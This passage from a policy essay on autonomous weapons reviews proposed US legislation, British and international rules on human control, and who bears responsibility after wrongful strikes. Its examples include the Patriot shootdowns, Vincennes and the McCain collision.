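Kelly's rules on skill are firmer because neither qualification applies to them. Operators would be regularly assessed on manual target identification, threat assessment and engagement procedures. The stated aim is to ensure that they can carry out the mission by other means when the autonomous system is unavailable or unreliable. The bill sets no frequency or pass mark, so a short yearly test might technically satisfy it. Still, this is the only provision in these texts that would directly address the skill decay that worried Bainbridge.

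The bill would also create formal training programmes with mandatory practice in jammed conditions, including the loss of satellite navigation. Crews would retrain when software changes, which is useful because an update can change which mistakes a classifier makes without changing anything on the display.

The bill would require records of target selection data, decision logic and operator actions, in enough detail for a review after an engagement. It does not specifically mention the weapon's mode. It should, because the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown depended on the mode.

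The Pentagon would also have to keep a central repository of failures and near misses, modelled on aviation safety reporting. Near misses would include cases in which a system selected the wrong target but nobody fired. Before 2003, such a repository might have revealed a pattern in the anecdotes about Patriot's near misses in 1991. Operators could report unreliable equipment or bad interfaces "without fear of reprisal", which might encourage a sailor to keep complaining about an identification system that has been failing for weeks.

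Another section would establish a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Office by law. Its staff could provide some of the independent checks that were apparently missing at Minab.

A bill would require the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without supervision before the Pentagon fields it. As part of the process, an independent team would try to defeat the weapon by jamming, spoofing and disrupting its communications. These tests would probably be the best opportunity to find out whether a fall-back works. But certification depends on "ultimate human responsibility", and the bill's definition of that phrase repeats the words "when appropriate given system design".

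### The exemption in the Coons–Reed bill

The Coons–Reed bill is more favourable to autonomy. Its stated policy is to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence" to the extent practicable, with continuous and rigorous human oversight. People would have to monitor deployed weapons consistently and be able to disengage or deactivate any that behave in unintended or illegal ways.

The bill sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment". Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail, and Level 2 covers those that pose moderate to high risk. These are really levels of danger, because the bill does not specify what a person has to do differently at each one.

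Its testing rules are more precise. Testers would have to identify new "operating states", and the director of testing could require extra tests of each one, or of the whole system when an update alters the possible changes between states. A fall-back mode is an operating state, so these tests could examine the mode and the handover into it. Under these rules, testers of the McCain's steering would have had to look at what happened when control moved between stations.

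Under the bill, approval would last three years, and a "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon would not need separate approval. This exemption saves work when a company changes a wing or a battery. It is riskier for AI, because a small software update can produce new errors, though the bill separately requires testing after changes.

The Coons–Reed bill's exemptions go further than those in Directive 3000.09. The directive exempts supervised defensive weapons from senior review but not from its design rules. The bill would exempt them from the bill's own policy, review and requirement for a means to disengage. This may make little difference in practice, because a weapon without any way to intervene would hardly count as operator-supervised. But the safeguard would then depend on the definition of "operator-supervised" instead of an explicit requirement.

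More controversially, the bill would exempt some weapons that nobody continuously monitors. The Secretary of Defense would first have to find that such a weapon is safer and more reliable for its task than approved alternatives that are continuously supervised. The Secretary would then notify the congressional defence committees, and the exemption would take effect unless one of them objected within 30 days.

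The idea is defensible. Human supervision can add errors, and a law that always insisted on it could require the more dangerous of two weapons. The difficulty is that "safer" depends on the conditions of the comparison. Suppose the unsupervised weapon attacks the wrong target in 1% of normal engagements and the supervised one in 2%. When an enemy is spoofing the sensors, the rates are 20% and 5%, because a person catches many of the errors. If a share $f$ of engagements involves spoofing, the two weapons are equally safe when:

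$$1(1-f)+20f = 2(1-f)+5f \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=\frac{1}{16}$$

The unsupervised weapon is safer only if spoofing affects fewer than about 6% of engagements. The rate might be below that in testing but above it in a war against a capable enemy.

Under the bill, a weapon that qualifies for the exemption needs neither constant monitoring nor a means to disengage. But a weapon that is safer without constant supervision might be safer still if a person could disengage it. Congress could drop the monitoring requirement and still require a means to disengage wherever a communications link exists.

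### Schiff's wide definition and Beyer's narrow ban

Senator Adam Schiff's bill S. 4697 would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, according to its official title. Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) also defines autonomous weapons broadly, as those that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further intervention or communication. Kelly's definition covers weapons that can "select and engage" targets.

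Read literally, the word "or" in Schiff's definition means that it would include a drone that only identifies vehicles for a person to attack, and a missile that homes in on a target its crew has chosen. A wide definition leaves fewer loopholes, but a fall-back rule for all these weapons would have to be very general or full of exceptions.

Representative Don Beyer took a much narrower approach in 2023, joining Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Ken Buck in seeking to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Such a ban needs no fall-back because humans make the decision from the start. But it would not stop AI from shaping the information that reaches the president. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in June 2026 to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well, which would address part of that problem.

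### The 2027 defence bill

Few of these bills had much chance of passing on their own. Their sponsors' best option was to add them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft largely followed the Coons–Reed bill and added substantial parts of Kelly's. It required ways to supervise, intervene in and end an engagement, fail-safes for manual control, records of target selection and a repository of incidents. It also banned using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but left out Gillibrand's ban on nuclear targeting.

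The contents list of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's defence bill, also includes an assessment of how AI affects "warfighter skill retention". An assessment would not require anyone to practise taking over from an AI system, but it could produce measurements of military personnel doing so, which are now scarce.

The Arms Control Association presents the draft's list of features as an attempt to explain the directive's vague phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", while NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* observes that the draft does not detail what such judgment would look like. Both descriptions are fair, because the draft specified equipment that makes judgment possible but not how long an officer should look at a target or what evidence the officer needs.

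The House committee's version prescribed less detail. It told the Pentagon to update its own policy on autonomous weapons within a year. But according to Basumallik and colleagues, the new policy would have to include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating the use of force.

The Senate version would have given an officer the controls, and the House version would have named the officer who was supposed to use them, which the other US texts do not do. Together, they would have formed most of a complete protocol.

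The House passed its bill on 22 July. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include "robust guardrails" in the final act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, based on the House bill and its own draft.

The opening titles of the compromise *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contain several sections on autonomy, including one headed "Operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels" and one on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones. Another section covers deputy directors for the office that tests weapons. These headings suggest that Congress wants more autonomy, with some attention to testing.

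Neither the committee's announcement nor those opening titles show whether negotiators kept the Senate's manual fail-safes, engagement records, incident repository or nuclear ban, or the House's rule on identifying the responsible people. The Senate committee had placed its AI rules much later in its bill, so their absence from the opening titles is no evidence that negotiators removed them. All of these provisions should count as proposals, especially as the compromise was not yet law on 8 December.

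### The case for faster adoption

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the Pentagon's general objection to caution in an AI strategy memo on 9 January 2026. He wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Basumallik and colleagues). On this view, a safeguard that delays a useful weapon also leads to deaths, because soldiers must fight without the weapon.

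Many in Congress share the aim of expanding the military's use of autonomous systems. The House Armed Services Committee's one-page summary, *FY27 NDAA*, promotes the bill as accelerating these systems, and the Coons–Reed bill would make their maximum use official policy. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which safeguards are worth the delay.

The objection is strongest against a strict requirement for manual control, which could add controls, communications equipment and months of testing to a cheap drone that may fly only once. It is much weaker against records and skill tests, because keeping a log does not delay a shot and a crew can take a manual identification test while the factory is still building the weapon.

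Supporters of flexibility also worry that Congress will write laws that fit only today's technology. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit them. They also suggest that the Pentagon might keep some power to depart from the rules. An expiry date suits technical details such as testing methods better than it suits the duty to name a responsible officer, because that duty doesn't depend on the technology.

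The government would cause some of the delay itself. The Senate draft and Kelly's bill both rely on the Pentagon's operational test office, but the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. If a much smaller office had to check every autonomous weapon, the checks would be slow or superficial. Officials could then cite the backlog as proof that safeguards obstruct the military.

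Gillibrand, who wrote some of the Senate provisions, made the opposing case in a statement to NOTUS: "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm."

### Britain and the Political Declaration

Britain's Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It turns five ethical principles from 2022 into instructions for people who develop, buy and use military AI. Each defence organisation must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and projects with greater ethical risks need approval at a higher level.

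The British principles are strongest on responsibility. They require people to establish clearly who is responsible for an AI system and to define how humans will control it from development to disposal. Separate British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American phrase about human judgment, this wording allows the involvement to come before launch.

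A senior officer for AI can make sure that a project has a fall-back plan, but that officer will not always be in the operations room, so the plan has to name the person on watch who takes over. The principles support having such a plan but do not provide one.

The Political Declaration extends similar ideas to more states, but it is not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it. Its measures include senior oversight of high-consequence uses, rigorous testing, auditable documentation and safeguards against failure, such as the ability to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

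The declaration calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias, which neither of the two Senate bills addresses by name. Skitka's experiments suggest that such training would reduce errors of commission but not of omission. To reduce both, a country would therefore need to supplement training with alarms or periods of manual operation.

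An early version from February 2023 also called for human control over actions critical to decisions on nuclear weapons. The version that countries began endorsing in November 2023 leaves this out.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a binding treaty by 2026, while the United States has preferred non-binding commitments.

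In 2023 the group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. It also agreed that states should train the weapon's operators. The limits on weapons resemble those in Directive 3000.09, but the agreed text does not specify what a weapon should do when it reaches one.

The group has since worked on a longer draft that might become the basis of a treaty. A version from May 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The word "control" matters for fall-backs because, unlike "judgement", it suggests that somebody can still affect what happens after launch. For this reason, the United States has long resisted making human control the standard.

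The group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026, which was due to consider its work. Even a full agreement there could not have created binding rules by December, because a new protocol to the convention takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it. It then binds only the states that join. The closest treaty law to a lost-link rule is still the law on mines.

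### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was short and included no way to verify compliance, but both governments published it.

A broader understanding from November 2026 is less certain. After President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

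The word "involved" would also need a definition. It could describe an officer who spends an hour checking a target, one who approves it in 20 seconds, or one who launched a drone three hours earlier. A more useful agreement might start with a single dangerous situation. For example, each country could promise that its armed drones will hold fire and turn back if they lose their link near the other's ships. Each navy could at least see whether the other's drones turned back.

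## Who is responsible when a fall-back is used, ignored or fails?

A rule that armed drones must hold fire and turn back when they lose their link does not determine who is responsible if one attacks anyway. After a wrongful strike, a court can convict someone of a crime, a navy can reprimand an officer, and a state can pay compensation to the victims' families. These responses have such different standards that the officer who took control under a fall-back plan may be the first person investigators question and still not be guilty of anything.

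### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the ordinary rule that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts, are free to decide and have alternatives. With most machines, the operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as its operating manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

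A machine that keeps learning after delivery upsets this division. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that remembers what each stretch of ground looked like and how hard it was to cross, and falls into a hole because of what it has learned. The operator never steered it there. The programmer wrote a sound program and could not have known what the rover would encounter on Mars. Neither had enough control to be responsible, which leaves a gap in responsibility.

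Few weapons now in use seem to learn on the battlefield. Engineers usually train a classifier, test it and leave it unchanged until the next update, so Matthias's argument applies less directly. But an unchanged neural network can still behave in ways its makers didn't expect, because nobody can simply read what it has learned.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, develops the problem into an argument against using such weapons at all. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, perhaps because it calculated that guarding them would cost too much. The argument has five steps:

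1. A just war requires that somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer about the weapon's limits, or if it made choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon really chose its own target, because the commander's orders did not determine that choice.
4. The machine is not responsible, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
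5. Nobody else is left, so using the weapon is wrong.

Sparrow defends the first step of his argument as a minimum of respect for the enemy, whose relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and why it happened. He thinks it would be unfair to commanders if an army decided that they always take the blame. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too young to bear the blame themselves.

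Sparrow thinks that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem only until faster combat and jammed links pushed armed forces to drop the requirement. Even before then, a pilot who fires at an icon that software has marked as hostile is relying on a judgment the pilot did not make. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in a similar position.

### Replies to the argument

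The argument depends on a machine that makes real choices but cannot answer for them. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects this idea as incoherent, according to its abstract. A critic can argue that if the weapon truly decides for itself, it should bear responsibility for its decisions, and that otherwise its "decisions" result from what people designed and ordered.

Sparrow accepts something close to this for existing weapons and compares them to long-range artillery. A commander who orders a barrage accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place, and remains responsible when they do. A classifier that mistakes a jet for a missile has no reasons of its own, so it seems much closer to a stray shell than to Sparrow's vengeful aircraft. The hard question for the systems armed forces use today is therefore which people are responsible, and for how much.

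Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a harm can be foreseeable even if nobody could predict exactly how it would happen. Everyone who uses a classifier knows that it will sometimes be wrong, so a commander cannot call a mislabelled aircraft unforeseeable merely because nobody knew which aircraft it would be. Their argument mostly concerns civil liability, where the result is compensation, and does not show that anyone is guilty of a crime.

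Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. They call this "blank check" responsibility. It partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, since the person has agreed to it, and it could work well for resignations and public apologies. But a criminal court could not use it, because agreeing to take the blame does not give the person knowledge of the strike or the power to prevent it.

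### Tracing a strike back to a person

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) "traces" responsibility back to earlier choices. For example, drunk drivers may be unable to control their cars when they crash, but they are still responsible because they chose to drink knowing that they would drive.

Their tracing condition applies this idea to machines. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects.

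The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know that its classifier fails in fog, but assume that commanders will decide when to use it. The commanders accept that responsibility but believe the classifier works in any weather. Everyone has acted in good faith, but nobody satisfies the condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would call this a responsibility gap.

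A fall-back plan can help by naming an officer, who then knows that others will expect answers. The officer still needs training to understand the classifier. Officers also have a duty to check before the watch begins whether the system will leave enough time to refuse a shot, and designers should make this easy to find out.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a former war-crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would need to consider before sending out an autonomous weapon, including whether the enemy could tamper with the software, whether staff could switch the weapon off immediately and how well those staff were trained. This is a lot to expect of one person. The general could rely on specialists for much of it, but would need to know which questions to ask them.

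### What makes a person guilty

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal liability usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined, makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally. An officer who honestly mistakes an airliner for a missile lacks that intention. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, meaning that someone knowingly took a serious risk without justification. Carelessness is not normally enough for a war crime, but armed forces can punish it as dereliction of duty.

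The person must also have had a real opportunity to act. An officer who had two seconds to stop a missile is in a different position from one who had two minutes, even if the same plan named both as the person in control.

Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes by subordinates under their effective control. Broadly, the commander must have known or had reason to know about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This rule works poorly when a machine error causes the harm. Software cannot commit a crime, because it has no criminal intent, and a commander cannot punish it. If the operator only made an honest mistake, no subordinate has committed a crime that the commander could be liable for.

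The commander might still be directly guilty. For example, a commander who sends a weapon into a city knowing that it cannot tell civilians from soldiers has made an unlawful decision, whatever the weapon then does.

A commander's knowledge also builds up over time. After one mistaken shootdown, a commander may be able to argue that nobody expected the fault. If the same fault causes a third shootdown and the weapon is still in automatic mode, the decision to leave it there starts to look reckless. A fall-back protocol can strengthen the case against such a commander, because each recorded alarm is a warning that the commander received or should have received.

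Military doctrine gives commanders a wider responsibility than criminal law does. According to Hepworth and colleagues, Australian doctrine distinguishes what a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) from what a commander does (make decisions and lead). On that view, commanders who let a subordinate or a machine make a decision still have to account for the result. They may lose their command over that result without committing a crime.

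### The responsibility of the state

A state can be responsible for a wrongful strike even if no individual is guilty. A 1907 Hague treaty on land warfare makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and requires it, where appropriate, to pay compensation for violations. Nobody has to prove what a particular officer was thinking. Soldiers deploy and switch on the weapon, so the state is responsible even if software chose the target.

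Responsibility still requires a violation. States can argue that a reasonable mistake about a target breaks no rule, which leaves room for dispute after almost any accident.

The Vincennes case never settled this point. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, alleging violations of two aviation treaties, according to the US Department of Justice. The department advised that the government could pay a settlement from the Judgment Fund, public money set aside for court judgments and settlements. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States paid $131.8 million to end several disputes, according to an agreement filed with the court. This included $61.8 million for the airliner, or about $250,000 for each of the 248 Iranian victims. The United States did not admit legal liability.

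The companies that built the ship's combat system paid nothing under that agreement. Some of the victims' families sued the US government and several of these companies, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 under a rule that bars claims over wartime combat activities. Compensation between states may therefore be the only kind that families can realistically expect, and it depends on whether their own government pursues it.

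### Four versions of one strike

Suppose an air-defence battery shoots down a small passenger plane near a city and kills nine people. The battery's classifier had labelled the plane a cruise missile, but a second radar showed it flying too high and too slowly to be one. Trained crews need an average of 50 seconds to take over, as in the time budget for air defence. Who is most answerable depends on what happened in the last minute and a half, and sometimes on decisions made years before.

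| What happened | Most answerable | Who else may be | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer took over with 90 seconds left, misread the second radar and approved the shot | The officer | The commander, if the officer lacked training | The display, the officer's inputs and the crew's voices |
| An alarm sounded with 90 seconds left, but the officer dismissed it and left the battery in automatic mode | The officer | The commander, if crews routinely ignored alarms; the official who approved a poor alarm | The dismissal, plus earlier alarms and whether they were real |
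| The battery asked the officer to take over eight seconds before it was due to fire, then fired when no answer came | The official who approved the handover time | The commander, if drills had revealed the problem | The time of each step, and takeover times from drills |
| The battery had no mode in which a person could approve or refuse a target | The official who approved the design | The developer, if it hid a known fault; the commander who put the battery under an air route | Test reports, warnings to the buyer, the approval and the deployment order |

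The state is potentially responsible in every version, because its armed forces fired the missile.

The officer who took over and made the mistake had the time, information and authority to decide, so the fall-back has made it clear who decided. How serious the fault was depends on what the officer knew and did. If the officer looked at the second radar and misread it under stress, this was probably an honest mistake. If the officer never looked, it could be dereliction of duty. If the officer recognised a passenger plane and fired anyway, it was a crime. A log that records only "target approved" could not show which of these happened.

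The ignored alarm is harder to judge. If only one alarm in seven is real, as in the earlier example, an officer who dismisses one will usually be right. But a one-in-seven chance of shooting at the wrong aircraft is serious, and this officer had enough time to check. Dismissing the alarm would therefore be hard to defend, unless the commander had told crews to ignore such alarms to keep up the pace, in which case much of the responsibility moves to the commander.

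Nobody could have taken over in eight seconds, so the officer in that version should not be blamed for failing to. The official who approved the handover time has more to explain. If drills had shown that crews need 50 seconds, the official knew or should have known that the fall-back would not work. If nobody had run drills, the official approved the fall-back without checking whether a crew could use it.

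The lack of a fall-back is not always a fault. If the battery's only task were to stop missiles that arrive within five seconds, a person could not usefully approve each shot, and leaving out an approval mode might be sensible. But this battery also covered slow aircraft near a city, so investigators would want to know whether the developer offered an approval mode, who decided against it and why. A developer that disclosed the classifier's error rate has a much better defence than one that concealed it. A commander who had read the warnings has a weaker defence than one who had not.

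### The moral crumple zone

Under a fall-back plan, the officer at the console is the easiest person to find after an accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) warns that this person often takes the blame for failures they could do little to prevent. Taking the blame protects the machine's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish's examples include the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. According to police, the driver had been streaming a television show and so was partly to blame, but the job was to watch a machine that rarely needed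 help, which people do badly.

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported in August 1988 that Navy leaders had feared for the reputation of Aegis, but that the leaked findings of the Vincennes inquiry blamed sailors who had misread the system's data.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give several patients massive overdoses. Its display showed technicians that it had not delivered a dose when it had. The public learned of the accidents almost two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish thinks operators are more likely to be blamed straight after a highly publicised accident. Most wrongful strikes become known in this way.

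A timed record of a handover could make it harder to assign responsibility, even though it may appear to show exactly who had control and when. For the eight-second handover, a simple log would show that the battery offered control to a named lieutenant at 02:14:07 and fired at 02:14:15. Anyone who saw only those two lines might conclude that the lieutenant was in charge.

Elish describes a similar effect in aviation. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have malfunctioned. A weapon maker could use a ten-second handover rule in the same way, and its responsibility would seem to end once the ten seconds had passed.

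The recorded time becomes useful when investigators can compare it with how long trained crews need. With the same average of 50 seconds and standard deviation of ten as before, a bell curve gives these results:

| Time the officer had | Share of trained crews who would finish in time |
|---|---|
| 8 seconds | Almost none |
| 45 seconds | 31% |
| 60 seconds | 84% |
| 70 seconds | 98% |

Most trained officers would fail if given 45 seconds, so when an officer does, investigators should first ask why the system allowed so little time. Failing when given 70 seconds is unusual enough to justify a close look at what the officer did, but it does not prove negligence, because about one blameless officer in 44 would also need more than 70 seconds.

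A handover record is therefore fair to the officer only if it comes with drill times and a copy of what the display showed. The officer should also be able to refuse control when there is too little time, which would put the weapon in its safe state. Without that option, accepting control is a formality. But refusing would leave people unprotected from a real missile, so the commander needs to decide beforehand when a refusal is acceptable.

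### What a log can prove

The ship's data tapes were essential evidence in the Vincennes case. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* reports that they showed the airliner sending a Mode III identification signal, but several of the ship's crew had reported a Mode II signal on a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Data from another American ship, USS Sides, matched the tapes.

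The inquiry also corrected the Pentagon's first account. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the inquiry found that the plane was climbing inside the corridor. Without recordings, the mistaken account might have been much harder to disprove.

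Accounts of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown still conflict on whether the launch was deliberate, which matters for responsibility. In Hawley's account, the tactical director unintentionally let the machine fire. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the official summary stated that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which would mean a person decided to fire. A published record of the order's exact words and each launcher's mode could show which account is right.

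Logs are limited evidence of guilt. The Vincennes tapes show what data the ship received, but not what a frightened sailor believed when reading it. A log of button presses can't prove intent either, although voice recordings may help. The armed force under investigation also usually owns the log. Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, recommends tamper-resistant records that link each stage of a system's life, from collecting its training data to using it in combat, to identifiable people. These would let investigators trace a wrong label back to whoever approved the data, instead of stopping at the officer who saw the label last. Keeping a copy outside the unit would make it harder for anyone involved to alter the record.

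### Designers or soldiers?

If the people who designed and approved a machine made the most important decisions, perhaps they should bear most of the responsibility. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues for this in an essay published by the Modern War Institute at West Point. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. A system that fires too readily at white vans will kill civilians, while one that is too cautious will let attackers through. He thinks leaders should choose the balance between these risks in advance, because a tired operator with a few seconds and no extra information is unlikely to improve on it.

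Operators would still watch for signs that the whole system was failing, but they would not be the main safeguard against each wrong shot. Everyone in the chain would be accountable according to their fault. An engineer who followed sound procedures would be treated differently from one who ignored a known failure, as military law already distinguishes an honest mistake from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing.

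The scale of design decisions supports Santoro. An official who approves a classifier accepts its error rate for every flight in a war, while an officer on watch decides about only a few aircraft at a time. But it would be hard to convict the official of a crime, since they did not intend any particular death and may have approved the system years earlier. Demotion, dismissal or the loss of a contract are more realistic penalties.

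Ray Ramos, a former Army Ranger platoon leader, defends human judgment in decisions to shoot in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). In August 2009, Ramos's platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in Afghanistan when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters. Ramos authorised the platoon to shoot, and it hit two American Rangers, who survived. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.

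Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the information, but should not make the final decision in close ground combat. A soldier can consider why a child is crouching beside a road, while a computer only compares patterns.

The incident in Afghanistan supports both writers. Ramos's judgment failed when all the evidence pointed the same way, as Santoro would expect, but nobody had to investigate for months to find out who had made the decision. Ramos also accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler settings such as high altitude and the open ocean. Yet the Patriot and Vincennes crews made their mistakes against aircraft in flight, so someone still needs to answer for errors in uncluttered settings.

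### Who answered for Patriot, Vincennes and McCain

| Incident | Deaths | What happened to the people involved |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | 2 | No charges or discipline |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | 1 | An Army board recommended a reprimand, but Central Command took no disciplinary action |
| Vincennes and Flight 655, 1988 | 290 | One officer received a letter of censure, which the Defence Secretary withdrew |
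| Collision of the McCain, 2017 | 10 | The captain and a chief petty officer pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, and the Navy removed several senior commanders |

The American inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That seems fair to the crew, who had followed their rules and training. The Ministry of Defence summary of the British inquiry lists eight contributory factors, including the missile classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the planning of aircraft routes. People had made decisions about all of these, but nobody was disciplined for them either. This is a problem for Santoro's approach, because when responsibility is spread across a long chain of people, no one may be held responsible.

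The Vincennes inquiry faulted the officer coordinating air defence for not adequately checking information before passing it to the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew the officer's letter of censure, even though it would not have gone into the officer's personnel file, saying that with so much publicity there was "no such thing as a non-punitive letter" (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*). His decision kept the officer from becoming the crumple zone, but nobody else took the blame. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon planned to modify the Aegis displays, which suggests that officials thought the equipment had contributed.

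The Navy was much stricter after the McCain collision. The captain received a reprimand, lost some pay and agreed to retire, and the chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the steering system lost a rank. Two days after the collision, the Navy also removed the admiral in charge of the Seventh Fleet, which had suffered several accidents that year. The senior dismissals fit the NTSB's finding that weak oversight was the main cause. The Navy does not seem to have punished anyone for the design of the touch-screen controls.

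The McCain was not in combat, and dereliction of duty requires only negligence, so its officers had fewer excuses than the Patriot and Vincennes crews. But combat does not always protect people from punishment. After American Rangers mistakenly shot and killed Corporal Patrick Tillman in Afghanistan in 2004, the Army disciplined seven soldiers, with penalties ranging from reprimands to removal from the regiment, according to the US Army's *Army Announces Results of Further Review of Reports*. Investigators may find it easier to blame soldiers who fire rifles than a crew whose computer has shown them a missile. But the cases also differed in other ways, and there are too few of them to show how much the automation mattered.

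Families do not necessarily want punishment. Dennis White, whose son Nathan died in the F/A-18, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the Patriot operators responsible. But the military took more than 20 months to release its findings, and the public summary did not explain why the operators had mistaken a jet for a much faster missile.
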